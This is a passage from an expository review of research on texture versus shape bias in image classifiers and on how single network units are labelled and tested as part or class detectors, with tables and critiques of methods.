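Kim and colleagues built a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, which puts shape and texture in separate pictures. It has ten classes with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each class has 300 pictures. To make a shape picture, they isolated the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

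The score uses the rank of the correct class among all the classes the network can predict:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for picture $i$. A picture counts 1 if the correct class comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/100 if it comes hundredth. Shape and texture each get their own score, so a network can do well or badly on both. The last column of the table gives shape bias on the original conflict pictures, as Kim and colleagues measured it.

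| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| BagNet-17 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.8% |
| BagNet-33 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 6.2% |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 26.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.56 | 0.57 | 22.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 29.4% |
| ResNet-50, a modern training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 20.5% |
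| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 73.8% |

The last two rows show that the ratio can be misleading. The modern recipe makes ResNet-50 much better at recognising outlines and somewhat better at recognising textures, but hardly changes its shape bias. Adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand input changes designed to cause errors, more than triples shape bias, yet the resulting network recognises outlines less well than the standard one on the new benchmark.

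On this test, the BagNets, which use bags of small visual words, recognise rearranged textures very well and outlines poorly. The standard ResNet-50 is about equally good at both, so its visual words can't all be surface textures. Its score on the contour pictures, which contain no surface texture, is more than twice that of BagNet-33, so it probably uses stretches of contour longer than 33 pixels. Among the convolutional networks, shape sensitivity rises with the width of the receptive field, with a rank correlation of 0.94, while texture sensitivity tends to fall. Kim and colleagues note that these trends don't prove that the receptive field is the cause, because the networks also differ in depth and accuracy.

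A complete outline contains both the parts of an object and their arrangement, so the benchmark cannot show whether a network recognises an hourglass from its overall form or from two curved pieces of contour. The benchmark also covers only classes for which one cue is distinctive. When Kim and colleagues tried less distinctive classes, the expected effects of shape-focused training were no longer statistically significant. The scores therefore show which cues a network can use when they are clear, but it may use different cues for less distinctive classes, such as terriers.

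Their argument that the new benchmark is better is also partly circular. They chose some training methods that they expected to increase the preference for shape and others that they expected not to, then counted results that matched these expectations as evidence that the benchmark was valid. They expected adversarial training to have no effect, but a critic could reply that it does make a network favour shape when the cues conflict, whatever its effect on how well the network recognises white lines on black.

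### The effect of training

The same architecture can have very different shape biases depending on its training. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by giving each ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, which makes texture useless as a clue to the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Its top-5 accuracy on them was 79.0%, compared with 48.9% for BagNet-33 and 10.0% for BagNet-9. Small patches are therefore much less informative without the original textures, and the ResNet-50 must have learned to use larger patterns. It also reached 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs without training on them, compared with 92.9% for the standard network.

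Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolution itself makes shape harder to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images of large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, which transformers use to exchange information between positions, made little difference. Shape bias after ImageNet training was 20.2% with attention and 23.2% with convolution.

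The preparation of the training pictures mattered more. Standard training uses random crops that can be as small as 8% of a photograph. Such a crop often contains only part of an object, which makes overall shape an unreliable clue but leaves textures such as fur visible. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% and VGG-16's from 11.2% to 15.8%. Hermann and colleagues then combined larger random crops with changes to colour, blur and noise. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with each row adding to the changes in the row above.

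| Training | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent distortion, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The share of pictures in which the network named the shape more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias here is not just an effect of the ratio. The standard network named neither shape nor texture in about 40% of the pictures. The loss of 5.5 points on ImageNet suggests that local surface detail is useful for that task. Hermann and colleagues mention dog breeds as a possible reason, because many breeds have similar shapes.

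They also found that networks encode more shape information than their classifications reflect. A linear classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of AlexNet identified the shape in 77.9% of conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Shape accuracy fell in the later layers of both networks, including across global average pooling in ResNet-50. The drop across pooling would be expected if the positions of activations carry some of the shape information, but pooling also leaves the classifier with far fewer numbers to work with, which could itself lower accuracy.

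### The dispute in 2026

Burgert and colleagues concluded from their suppression experiments that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that this comparison is hard to interpret because the shape and texture manipulations may have removed different amounts of information about the category. They tried to make those amounts equal.

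They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and computed a ratio $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

$$1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}},$$

which is zero if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. To reduce texture, they blurred the pictures. To disrupt shape, they warped the pictures smoothly instead of shuffling squares, which avoids seams. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, kept less accuracy after blurring than after warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

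Matching the damage is an improvement, but the result depends heavily on the choice of alterations. Blurring removes thin contours and small parts such as eyes along with the texture. Warping bends a dog but leaves its head attached to its neck, so it hardly tests whether a network needs the parts in order. The measure of damage is also questionable because Jiang and colleagues fitted it, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 pictures they then altered. Some of the original separation between categories may therefore be a chance pattern that almost any alteration would destroy. The researchers limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, pictures and features they used.

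Other recent work still finds or assumes a texture bias. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly follow texture on a new set of conflict pictures and that training with language shifts them towards shape. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) still use the original conflict pictures to compare networks with people. They also cite evidence that blurring the inputs of an ordinary classifier partly reproduces the shape bias of generative models, which learn the structure of images and not just their labels. A high shape bias may therefore come partly from a lack of fine detail, rather than from an ability to put parts together.

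In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) show how much the usefulness of such detail depends on the classes. They compared a standard ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, with a version whose filters cover a wider area because they have gaps between their weights. They retrained only the final layer for each test. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% and on silhouettes from 92.9% to 95.0%, but lowered it on dog breeds from 71.5% to 45.0%. They attribute the loss to weaker use of texture. However, filters with gaps could also miss the fine structure of a dog's eyes and muzzle, so the result fits a vocabulary of small, shaped parts equally well.

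## Matching single units to labelled parts

The texture experiments record only a network's final classifications, so they don't show whether any single unit responds to dog faces. One way to find out is to collect the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and ask people what the pictures have in common. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2014, a year before they wrote of a bag of words. Later researchers replaced human judgement with labelled images and detection scores, and found fewer clean part detectors.

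### Naming units by their strongest responses

Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and the other on images of 205 kinds of scene from Places.

1. They ran about 200,000 photographs through the network, roughly half of scenes and half of objects, and kept the ones that activated the unit most.
2. Using their covered-patch estimate of the region that affects the unit, they cut out the part of each photograph responsible for the response.
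3. Online workers looked at the top 60 cut-outs, named their common theme and marked any that did not fit. They also assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours through object parts to whole scenes.

A unit's precision is the share of its 60 cut-outs that fit the theme. A unit for legs reached 96%, one for lamps 84%, one for pool tables 70% and one for shrubs 54%. Zhou and colleagues counted only units above 75%, which left about 60% of the units in each layer.

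In both networks, early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects. The ImageNet network had more units for object parts, while the scene network had more for whole objects. Several units often detected the same kind of object. The scene network's last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' bodies and legs. In the scene network's last convolutional layer, 115 of the 256 units did not detect objects.

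The objects that had their own units were mostly useful for recognising scenes. Zhou and colleagues used a set of fully annotated scene photographs to count how many kinds of scene each object was the best clue to. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with this count (0.84) than with how often the object appeared in the photographs (0.54). This result supports the word "discriminative" in their later claim, at least for scenes.

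They also removed annotated objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct label, until the predicted label changed. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, a wall in 28% and a window in 21%. The scene network evidently relies on beds to recognize many bedrooms, but the test doesn't show that it detects them with a bed unit.

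The main weakness of the method is that it looks only at the 60 pictures, out of 200,000, that produce a unit's strongest responses. A unit could have a precision of 100% and still respond fairly strongly to thousands of pictures without a lamp, or miss most lamps. A part detector in the full sense has to respond weakly or not at all when its part is absent, and nobody can check this from the strongest responses alone.

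### Network Dissection

Asking people about every unit also becomes impractical for large networks. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes an automatic alternative that uses Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 468 scenes and 234 parts. Most of these labels apply to individual pixels. The procedure has four steps.

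1. Record the unit's feature map for every picture, and find the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the picture and mark the pixels above the threshold. They form a mask $M_k(x)$ for unit $k$ and picture $x$.
3. Lay this mask over the mask $L_c(x)$ of a concept $c$, such as "dog head", and compute the intersection over union across the pictures:

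$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

4. Repeat this for all concepts. The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest score and counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04.

To see what a score of 0.04 means, suppose the pictures contain a million pixels. The unit is active on 5,000 of them, dog heads cover 10,000, and the two overlap on 600. The union is 5,000 + 10,000 − 600 = 14,400 pixels, and 600 / 14,400 is 0.042, so the unit counts as a dog-head detector. Yet 88% of the pixels it is active on lie outside dog heads, and it misses 94% of the dog-head pixels.

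In general, if $P$ is the share of the unit's active area that lies on the concept and $R$ is the share of the concept's area that the unit marks, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/P + 1/R - 1}.$$

A unit passes even if both shares are only 8%. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, since the unit in the example would overlap with dog heads on only about 50 pixels by chance. A score just above 0.04 therefore indicates a real preference for a concept, but a much weaker one than the word "detector" suggests.

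The cutoff is strict for large concepts. If a concept covers more than an eighth of the pixels and the unit is active on 0.5% of them, the score can't exceed 0.04 even if every active pixel lies on the concept. The score can also differ from other measures of detection. When Zhou and colleagues tested their scene units on annotated photographs in 2014, the wardrobe unit had an overlap of 4.2% and the billiard-table unit 3.2%. But average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks true cases above false ones, was 12.7% for wardrobes and 42.6% for billiard tables. The best units were well above the cutoff, with an overlap of 24.6% for beds.

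According to the dissection study, changing the cutoff for counting a unit as a detector changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. Comparisons between networks are therefore safer than absolute counts. The labels also depend on the activation threshold. At 0.5%, one unit matched horses and another matched paintings, but with a looser threshold both matched the colour brown best. Like the workers' names, these labels describe what a unit responds to when its activation is highest.

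Raters mostly accepted the automatic names. They considered 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer interpretable, and approved the automatic names of these units in 71% of votes, compared with 91% for names that people had written. For the 16 units labelled as part detectors, the figures were 75% and 88%. The raters again saw only the strongest responses, so their votes support the names but don't show how reliable the units are.

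### Are single units special?

If the features of a network form a distributed code, a single unit might be no more meaningful than a random mixture of units. Network Dissection tested this on an AlexNet trained on scenes by applying a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer. The activations $f(x)$ at each position became $Qf(x)$, so each new unit was a random mixture of the original ones. A rotation loses no information, because the following layers can undo it by applying $Q^\top$.

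The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, and partial rotations had smaller effects. Rotation also reduced the number of matched concepts in a network trained on ImageNet, though by less. Training therefore aligns some concepts with single units, and an earlier finding that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as single units seems to be wrong for these networks.

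Accuracy did not depend on this alignment. The network reached 51.9% with its fully connected layers retrained on the original units, and 51.7% with them retrained on the rotated ones. The experiment compared single units only with random mixtures, so carefully chosen mixtures might still match concepts better than single units do.

Among networks trained on the same data, ResNet-152 had the most distinct detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This ranking favours networks with many units, but VGG-16 had the most detectors relative to its size. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training and is standard in ResNets, markedly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet.

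### A census of VGG-16

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They set the activation threshold at the top 1% instead of the top 0.5%, and took the concept masks from a separate network trained to outline objects and parts. With the cutoff for a match still at 0.04, the units matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

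These are counts of concepts, not units, and several units can match the same concept, as happened with "airplane" and "head". The outlining network could recognise 335 object classes and 1,452 parts, so the units matched 15% of the object classes but less than 2% of the parts. Bau and colleagues had lengthened the list of parts by adding the top, bottom, left and right half of each object. The units two layers earlier matched slightly more parts (25).

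The shortage of parts is not a serious problem for the bag-of-words reading of a scene network, because the parts of a living room are objects such as sofas. The census supports Zhou and colleagues' claim about scenes fairly well, but it provides much less evidence about the Lakeland terrier, whose visual words would have to be parts of a dog.

The airplane unit shows that the overlap score is only loosely related to usefulness. Its overlap with airplanes was only 9.0%, but when Bau and colleagues used its peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others, balanced accuracy was 85.6%. Balanced accuracy gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, so it does not measure what share of the pictures that activate the unit contain an airplane.

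### Testing units against annotated parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested the other half of the claim, about object parts. They used 105 parts from 16 classes in PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which people have outlined the parts of animals, vehicles and other objects. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then trained further to detect objects.

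The test was designed to be as easy as possible. The network saw only the inside of each object's box and a narrow margin around it, which prevented false detections elsewhere in the picture. It had also been trained on the same pictures. Each peak in a unit's feature map counted as a detection. A regression model, fitted separately for each pair of unit and part, then moved and resized the detection's box to fit the part. A detection was correct if its box had an intersection over union of at least 0.4 with the box of an annotated part. The regression step raised mean average precision for the best single units from 6.1% to 19.0%.

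Since one unit might detect only some versions of a part, they also searched for the combination of units that detected the part best. A genetic algorithm started with random sets of units, then kept and recombined the best sets over 100 generations. The table gives average precision, in per cent, for the last convolutional layer.

| Part | Best single unit | Best combination | Units in the combination |
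|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Aeroplane wing | 4.7 | 14.3 | 38 |
| Cat's eye | 4.3 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Cat's tail | 2.2 | 6.1 | 24 |
| Mean of 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

One unit detects people's heads as well as any combination the algorithm found. Detecting a cow's head takes 34 units, and the score is still lower. Combinations probably help because different units respond to different versions of a part, much as six units in the scene network responded to different lamps.

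Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as "emerging" if the best combination exceeded 30% average precision, a threshold they call generous. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed. These were mostly large parts, such as torsos and heads, or parts that distinguish a class well, such as the wheels of vehicles and the wings of birds. Eyes, tails and headlights scored badly. This may be partly because small parts are harder to localise on a coarse feature map. Average precision had a correlation of 0.7 with the size of the part relative to the object.

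The results look much better when the threshold is set without regard to false detections. For 71 of the 105 parts, some combination of units then found more than half of all instances. The units therefore respond to many parts, but also to other things, which makes them weak part detectors.

Parts emerged even without training for object detection. An AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet pictures reached a mean of 23.2% with combinations of units, close to the detection network's 24.2%. The scene-trained AlexNet reached 18.1%. VGG-16 scored 26.1% after training for detection but 22.1% as an ordinary classifier, so more layers did not consistently produce better part detectors.

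### What most units respond to

PASCAL-Part leaves out some parts that have names, such as door handles. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore had two annotators check each of AlexNet's 256 late units on each of the 16 classes. The annotators saw the ten pictures of the class that activated the unit most and decided whether at least seven showed the same thing.

For an average class, 7% of the units responded to a named part, 3% to background such as grass or road, and about 10% to something else, often a colour, a texture, a piece of a part or several parts together. Most of the rest showed no pattern the annotators could identify. One unit responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. It could combine several detectors, or it could detect a feature that wheels, legs and paws share but people have no word for.

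Much of the gap between this 7% and the 2014 result, where about 60% of units had a clear theme, comes from a difference in what annotators were shown. In 2014 they saw the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, from any class, whereas these annotators had to judge a dog-face unit on pictures of buses as well. A unit can look meaningless for most classes and still be a good detector for one. With 18 part units per class and 16 classes, the share of units that detect some part in some class could be far above 7%.

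The annotators were also more lenient than the detection test. They recognised 59 of the annotated parts in the units' responses, whereas the test found 34 using average precision. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overestimated the number of part detectors for the same reason, having looked only at a few strong activations.

### Which units matter for a class

A network could have few part detectors and still depend on them heavily. To measure how much a unit contributes to a class, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set its feature map to zero and recorded how far the class score fell, on average over the pictures of that class. If $s_i$ is the score of picture $i$ and $s_i^j$ the score without unit $j$, the contribution is

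$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} (s_i - s_i^j).$$

A unit counted as discriminative if its $\delta_j$ exceeded twice the standard deviation of all 256 contributions. On average, nine units per class met this criterion. The number is small partly because of the definition, since about six of 256 values drawn from any normal distribution centred on zero would exceed this threshold.

Removing whole groups gives stronger evidence. The average class score was 69.2 with all units. It fell by 48.6 when the researchers removed the nine or so discriminative units, and by 28.8 when they removed the other 247. This network depends on a few units for each class more clearly than the ResNet-50 of Wong and colleagues, in which the ten most heavily weighted units did about as well as all the others together. But this network only has to tell 20 classes apart, and detecting a single part can make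 that much easier, as a wheel does for distinguishing bicycles from sheep.

About 40% of the discriminative units responded to a named part, compared with 7% of all units. Another 30% responded to things like pieces or groups of parts, and 4% to background. The annotators saw no pattern in 18%. Someone who looks only at the most important units for a class, as Zhou and colleagues did in 2015, will therefore find a much higher proportion of part detectors than in the layer as a whole. Their examples may well be typical of important units, but fewer than half of those units respond to a named part.

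The same researchers also blacked out parts in the pictures. The score for bicycles depended on the wheels, and the score for cats on the head. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, but windows for buses. The parts whose removal lowered the score most also tended to have better detectors (a correlation of 0.65), which fits the idea that training produces detectors for useful parts. However, the drop in score correlated even more strongly with the size of the part (0.87). Blacking out a torso removes much more of the animal than blacking out an ear, so size could explain much of the correlation between the drop in score and the quality of the detectors.

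### Using units to find the parts of birds

In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) used single units to locate bird parts. They applied an AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet to photographs of 200 bird species, without training it further. For each unit in the last pooling layer, they calculated which pixels most affected its total activation and took the centre of the largest cluster of these pixels as the unit's location. Then, for each of 15 annotated parts, they picked the unit whose location was closest to the part on average.

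The chosen units missed their parts by an average of 16% of the diagonal of the bird's bounding box, slightly less than the error of a method designed for finding bird parts. But the 15 parts shared only five units. One unit was chosen for the beak, crown, forehead, throat, nape, breast and both eyes, another for the belly and both legs, and a third for both wings. The network evidently had a unit for the head region, but none that located the eye better. This agrees with the good scores for heads and poor scores for eyes in PASCAL-Part.

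Simon and colleagues then cut out a patch around each located part and gave a classifier features from both the patches and the whole bird. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 62.5%. Using part positions marked by people gave 62.7%, so the rough positions were good enough. Some of the gain may come from enlarging the patches, which lets the network detect details it would miss in the whole picture.

Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, dropped the part annotations and selected units by their arrangement. Let $\mu_{i,p}$ be the location of unit $p$ in picture $i$, $a_i$ the centre of the object and $d_p$ the unit's usual offset from that centre. For a single viewpoint, and ignoring pictures in which a unit is inactive, their method looks for a set of units $B$ that makes

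$$\sum_i \sum_{p \in B} \lVert \mu_{i,p} - a_i - d_p \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. A unit for birds' heads stays at a similar offset from the body and does well. A unit for leaves may respond anywhere around the bird and does badly. The full method allows several viewpoints, since a bird seen from the front has a different layout from one seen from the side.

The table compares a classifier without parts, one that adds patches around randomly chosen units, and one that adds patches around units with a consistent arrangement. VGG-19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG-16.

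| Pictures | Network | No parts | Random units | Consistent arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | AlexNet | 52.2% | 60.3% | 68.5% |
| Bird species | VGG-19 | 71.9% | 79.4% | 81.0% |
| Dog breeds | AlexNet | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| 256 varied objects | AlexNet | 71.4% | 72.4% | 72.6% |

Modelling the arrangement helped a lot for birds and dogs with AlexNet, less with VGG-19, and hardly at all for varied objects. These gains don't rule out a bag of words, because the final classifier received the patches' appearance but not their positions. The method used the arrangement to find units that stay on the animal, and the classifier could then treat their patches much like visual words.

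### Automatic names for units in newer networks

Recent labelling methods no longer need pictures with outlined parts. CLIP-Dissect, for example, takes a list of words and a set of unlabelled pictures, and uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, to find the word that best matches a unit's activations. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers and added a cut-off because some units may not have a clear label.

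The name given to a unit can depend on the choice of pictures. In an example from *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), CLIP-Dissect's name for one unit switched between "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles" as the number of pictures varied from 100 to 50,000. Network Dissection's names were also unstable for some networks, most of all ConvNeXt.

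*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for a unit's name. The model suggests a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on these pictures becomes the concept's score. This repeats for ten rounds, with the language model using the scores so far to suggest a better concept. For one unit, the search moved from an early guess of "pool table" to "weightlifting". A final step tries a more general term, which for this unit was "physical exercise".

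They tested the names on 100 units from the late layers of each network. The first score in the table is the probability that a generated picture of the named concept activates the unit more than a comparison picture does. The second is the correlation between the unit's activation on a picture and how well the name fits that picture, measured with SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

| Network | Probability of higher activation | Correlation |
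|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.081 |
| ResNet-50, trained on scenes | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.94 | 0.026 |
| DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels | 0.94 | 0.032 |

The names are nearly always right in the sense that pictures of the concept activate the unit. The first score is a somewhat lenient test of this, because the method chose each name for its high activation on generated pictures. Even the highest correlation, 0.081, means that the name accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the unit's activation. SigLIP's judgements are noisy and most concepts are rare, which would lower the correlation even for a good name. Still, the results resemble the earlier one for annotated parts, where units covered many parts but responded to much else.

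In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that a unit's name should be tested by how well it correlates with the unit's activations over all pictures. Rating only the pictures that activate the unit most strongly ignores its weaker activations and any pictures that fit the name but leave the unit inactive. Rating every picture would cost about $600 per name, so they mainly showed people the pictures most informative about the correlation and corrected statistically for careless answers. This made the comparison about 150 times cheaper.

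In a comparison of labelling methods on two vision models, weighted mixtures such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" gave the best descriptions overall, better than those written by language models. If a mixture describes a typical unit best, the unit does not detect just one thing, but it could still contribute to a bag of visual words whose entries combine several concepts instead of naming a single one like "dog face".

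Few parts are matched even when researchers test combinations of units instead of single units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) introduces a method for learning such combinations and tests them with Network Dissection, using the same cutoff of 0.04. In a ResNet-18, 407 of 512 combinations passed. Together they matched 165 scenes, 66 objects, 22 textures and 11 parts.

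## Measuring whether one unit can identify a class

The pictures that activate a unit most strongly don't show how often it misses a class or responds to something else. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a unit whose top ten pictures all show cats may still be inactive for most other cats. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) adds that someone could deliberately build a network in which a unit's top pictures don't match what it usually responds to.

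### Hits, misses and false alarms

To treat a unit as a detector for a class, one picks a threshold and counts every picture with a higher activation as a detection. Detections of the right class are hits ($H$), and the other detections are false alarms ($F$). Below the threshold, pictures of the class are misses ($M$) and all others are correct rejections ($C$). Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{H}{H+F}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{H}{H+M}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{F}{F+C},$$

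$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} - \text{false-alarm rate}.$$

Informedness is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a unit that responds to the class no more often than to everything else. The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of detections that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The two can differ greatly for a rare class.

A unit can have high precision for a class but low recall. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc6, where each unit has a single activation per picture instead of a feature map. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. This gives a precision of 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. But the collection contained 1,241 Monarchs, so the unit's recall at that threshold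 is 59/1,241, or 4.8%. Its activation was exactly zero for 72 of the Monarchs. AlexNet had classified all 1,241 correctly, so it recognised those 72 without this unit.

A lower threshold raises recall. The unit's informedness peaks at 0.82, so it finds at least 82% of the Monarchs at that threshold. However, nearly all the pictures above the threshold show something else, because there were about 580 other pictures for every Monarch. Even a unit that found every Monarch and responded to 1% of the other pictures would have about 7,200 false alarms, which would give it an informedness of 0.99 but a precision of only 15%.

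### How many units a class needs

Agrawal and colleagues looked for units in AlexNet with both high precision and high recall. They cropped each labelled object in PASCAL VOC 2007 to its bounding box and recorded the largest activation of each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For every unit and each of the 20 classes, they calculated average precision, which summarises precision at all levels of recall. A unit scores well for the cat class, for example, only if its activation is higher for nearly all cats than for nearly all other objects.

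Only a few classes, such as bicycle, person, car and cat, had a unit that came close to identifying the class on its own. For most other classes, the precision of even the best units fell sharply at modest recall. The result for people is less impressive than it looks. A unit that responded at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the class's share of all objects, and people are by far the most common objects in PASCAL.

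To find out how many units a class needs, they trained a linear classifier for it on all 256 units and ranked the units by the size of their weights. They then trained new classifiers on only the top unit, the top two, three, five and so on. The table shows how many units some classes needed to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision obtained with all 256. "Fine-tuned" means that AlexNet was trained further on PASCAL after ImageNet.

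| Class | Half of full performance | 90% of full performance | 90%, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 | 10 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 | 25 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 | 30 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 | 50 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 | 80 |

Agrawal and colleagues say that most classes need around 30 to 40 units to reach 90% of full performance. The median over all 20 classes was 40 before fine-tuning and 35 after. Half of full performance took far fewer units, and seven classes needed three or fewer. So for some classes a few units carry much of the information, but getting most of the rest takes dozens more.

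The counts may be too high, because several units with large weights can carry the same information, and a better-chosen set of the same size might identify the class more accurately. The counts also reflect what a new classifier can extract from the units, which may differ from what AlexNet's later layers use.

The last fully connected layer before the output, fc7, changed much more with fine-tuning. The number of classes for which a single fc7 unit was enough to reach half of the full performance rose from seven to 18 of the 20. The median number of units needed for 90% of full performance fell from 36 to about 8. A network that has to distinguish only 20 classes can evidently develop units nearly dedicated to single classes in its late layers.

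### Shared units or separate vocabularies

Agrawal and colleagues also compared the top 50 units of each class with those of other classes. Two random lists of 50 units out of 256 would share about ten, or 19.5%. They found little overlap, though related classes tended to share more units. They took this as further evidence of a distributed code.

Little overlap could just as well suggest the opposite. In a distributed code, where each unit helps identify many classes, we would expect the lists to overlap a lot. If they don't, each class may have its own vocabulary, such as wheels and handlebars for bicycles and ears and muzzles for cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues interpreted a similar result this way. Their AlexNet had about nine discriminative units per class, and the 16 classes together had 105 different ones. They concluded that the network gets its discriminative power from a few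 filters specialised to each class.

The numbers don't strongly support either reading. Twenty lists of 50 have 1,000 entries drawn from only 256 units, so the average unit must appear on about four lists, however specialised the network is. With nine units per class, the 16 classes could have had completely separate vocabularies, since these would need only 144 units. But drawing nine units at random for each class would give about 110 different units, close to the 105 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found, so the amount of sharing is about what one would expect by chance.

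### Five thousand units and 721,536 photographs

Gale and colleagues searched for units that identify a class on a much larger scale. They ran the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded the activations of 233 units in the last convolutional layer, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, and scored the same units in several ways.

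Two of the scores made many units look highly selective. One was precision on the top 60 pictures, which exceeded 0.9 for 14 of the fc7 units. The other was an index of class selectivity from earlier work,

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}},$$

where $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activation for class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ its mean for all other pictures. This exceeded 0.9 for 1,487 of the fc7 units, two thirds of the sample.

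The index is a poor measure of whether a unit can detect a class because it uses only average activations. A unit that is inactive for every picture except one gets the maximum of 1 for that picture's class. One real unit scored 0.94 for a class, but only 11 of the 100 pictures that activated it most came from that class. Another scored 0.81 for maypoles and almost the same for chainsaws.

By stricter measures, however, no unit separated a class perfectly from all others. Gale and colleagues measured recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's pictures that activate a unit more than any picture from another class does. The best unit, again one for Monarchs, reached 8%. The highest informedness was 0.91, for another Monarch unit.

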